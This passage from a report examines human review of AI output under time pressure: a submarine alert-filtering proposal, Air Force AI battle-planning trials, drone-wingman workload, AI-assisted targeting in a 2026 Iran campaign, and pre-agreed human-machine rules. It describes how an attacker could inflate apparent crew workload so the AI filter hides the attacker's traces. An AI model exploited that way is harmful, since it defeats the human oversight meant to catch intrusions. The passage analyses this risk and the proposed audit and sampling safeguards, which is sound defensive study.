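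Designers usually handle this by showing people only the cases where the AI is unsure or the risk is high. Conklin and colleagues object that this approach treats the reviewer as equally capable at all times. They propose estimating the crew's load from data the submarine already records, without wearable sensors. The estimate would be high if there were a torpedo in the water, more than 15 vessels nearby, or three maneuvers in the past hour, and low during training exercises.

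The system would keep a separate estimate of exposure to cyberattack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside. During a routine radio session, workload is low and exposure is high, so the system would show the technician more alerts. When the crew is evading a torpedo and the submarine has no outside connection, it would hold back minor alerts. The system could handle each alert itself and keep a record, show the technician the riskiest step in its reasoning, show all the steps, or send the case to experts ashore if the submarine can reach them.

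All of this is a proposal. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, a hypothesis, and say that the thresholds need calibration. The method would suit a limited time budget far better than an EEG cap, because a computer can count vessels almost instantly. But it estimates the load of the whole control room and, like a task list, ignores how tired the technician is.

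An attacker who made the crew appear busy could also cause the system to hide more of the attacker's traces. Conklin and colleagues therefore exclude some signals, such as how fast the displays change, from their estimate of how busy the crew is. But elsewhere they include the volume of alerts, which an attacker might well be able to raise. They accept that hiding alerts could make the technician complacent, and want the system to keep every hidden case for audit and regularly send a sample to a person.

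### Plans in seconds, checks in minutes

The US Air Force has been testing AI with its own personnel under time pressure. In its DASH experiments, software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, try them in a simulation.

In the second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three attack plans, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, so catching them would take expertise. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software was as accurate as people and that two companies'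 tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. The software would have to choose a handful to show, and how well it chose would matter more than how many plans it produced.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, faced problems outside their normal training, and worked under stress the organizers deliberately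 created. The company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could use.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical people. It shows that well-prepared software can plan faster and better than people facing an unfamiliar problem. A practised crew doing familiar work would presumably do better than 48 percent.

A designer deciding when an AI partner should step in needs the missing numbers as much as the published ones. The Air Force collected workload data in the second experiment, but Henley's account gives no workload figures. None of these accounts reports how long people took to check a plan, how many bad plans they caught, or what they understood about the situation afterwards. If checking takes ten minutes, getting a plan from the AI in eight seconds instead of making one in 16 minutes saves about six minutes, because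 operators would not need to check their own plan in the same way.

A larger experiment in May 2026 combined several tools. One captain said that the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the team had by then had a week's practice and that developers had been changing the tools in response to feedback. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. After a later experiment, an Air Force researcher said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up mental resources, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which reports the remark, gives no measurements of this.

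Participants' self-reports can't substitute for measurements of their performance. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), time limits substantially affected how well people performed but hardly affected what they reported about themselves.

### Pilots and their drone wingmen

The Air Force also plans to have fighter pilots command jet drones, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, from the cockpit. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) quotes a warning about this from Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," Cropsey told a conference on December 1, 2026. Speaking more generally, he said the mental load on operators was already overwhelming them.

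The service has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 drones by 2032, but it is not clear how many each pilot will command. Past suggestions range from three to eight, and each drone would take some of the attention the pilot needs for flying and fighting.

Cropsey gave no measurements, so this is an informed warning, not a finding. As a remedy, Cropsey asked for a simple set of decisions on an interface as intuitive as a phone's. Unlike a system that adapts to a pilot's workload, this design does not require measuring how busy the pilot is. But it relies on software to select what to leave out, and a pilot with seconds to act can't easily check what is missing.

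### Human review in the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how much pressure speed can put on human review. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Each review could have taken longer than 86 seconds, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared targets in advance. Judging the pressure on reviewers would require knowing how long each review took, which these figures don't show.

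Officials emphasize AI's speed. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited it with getting threat information to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports Conley's view that this protected many aircraft. A fast warning can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, because a pilot who avoids a nonexistent threat loses little, but this argument does not apply to choosing what to bomb.

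The main targeting system was Palantir's Maven, which combined intelligence from many sources and ran Anthropic's language model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

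Palantir rejects the charge against its software, saying that no evidence points to a fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic leaves the charge against its product open. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the final decision belongs to a human but that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

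Software can work as designed but rely on an out-of-date record, and the person who approves its recommendation may lack the time or information to notice. Human approval therefore does not show that the review could have caught the mistake. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what the reviewer saw, how long they had, and how often reviewers in the campaign rejected a recommendation.

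### Deciding before the rush

If there is no time for judgement during an event, people can do some of the judging beforehand. Neerincx and colleagues offer six guidelines for planning the work of human-machine teams, based on earlier research and two workshops with experts:

- Anticipate what is coming, including peaks in workload.
- Let the division of tasks change with urgency and load.
- Prepare routines and rehearse them.
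- Adapt how much information people get, and agree in advance on who may do what.
- Help people trust the system as much as it deserves.
- Keep monitoring performance, teamwork and people's condition.

The paper does not test these recommendations as a set. The most useful ones when a team has only seconds to act concern routines and agreements. As in sports, a team can prepare a "play", a coordinated response that a single word or key sets off. It can also make a work agreement that specifies when the AI partner may act alone.

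For example, before the drones take off, the operator and headquarters could agree that the AI partner will send each drone home at its last safe point unless the operator cancels, except in sectors that headquarters has marked as top priority. The operator then has ten minutes before takeoff to make the difficult comparison between losing a drone and leaving a gap in the search. When a drone's battery runs low, the operator only has to check whether the situation is the one they planned for.

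Agreements made in advance can be wrong for situations nobody foresaw. A drone might reach its turning point just as it finds people in the water, in a sector that nobody had marked. The team could add an exception, but every exception makes the rule harder to remember under pressure, and an operator who has forgotten the rule may be as surprised by the turn as one who never agreed to it. The team can rehearse the rule so that operators remember it, and rehearsal also shows how long people take to notice and cancel a turn.

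Some of the other advice is hard to follow under a short deadline. To keep trust at the right level, Neerincx and colleagues suggest software that prompts operators to question its output and consider alternatives. They think these prompts may be especially valuable under time pressure, but in the 60-second example, responding to one could use up all the time left for checking. The prompts would fit more easily into the debriefing, when no new images are arriving and the operator can go through the ones the AI partner got wrong.
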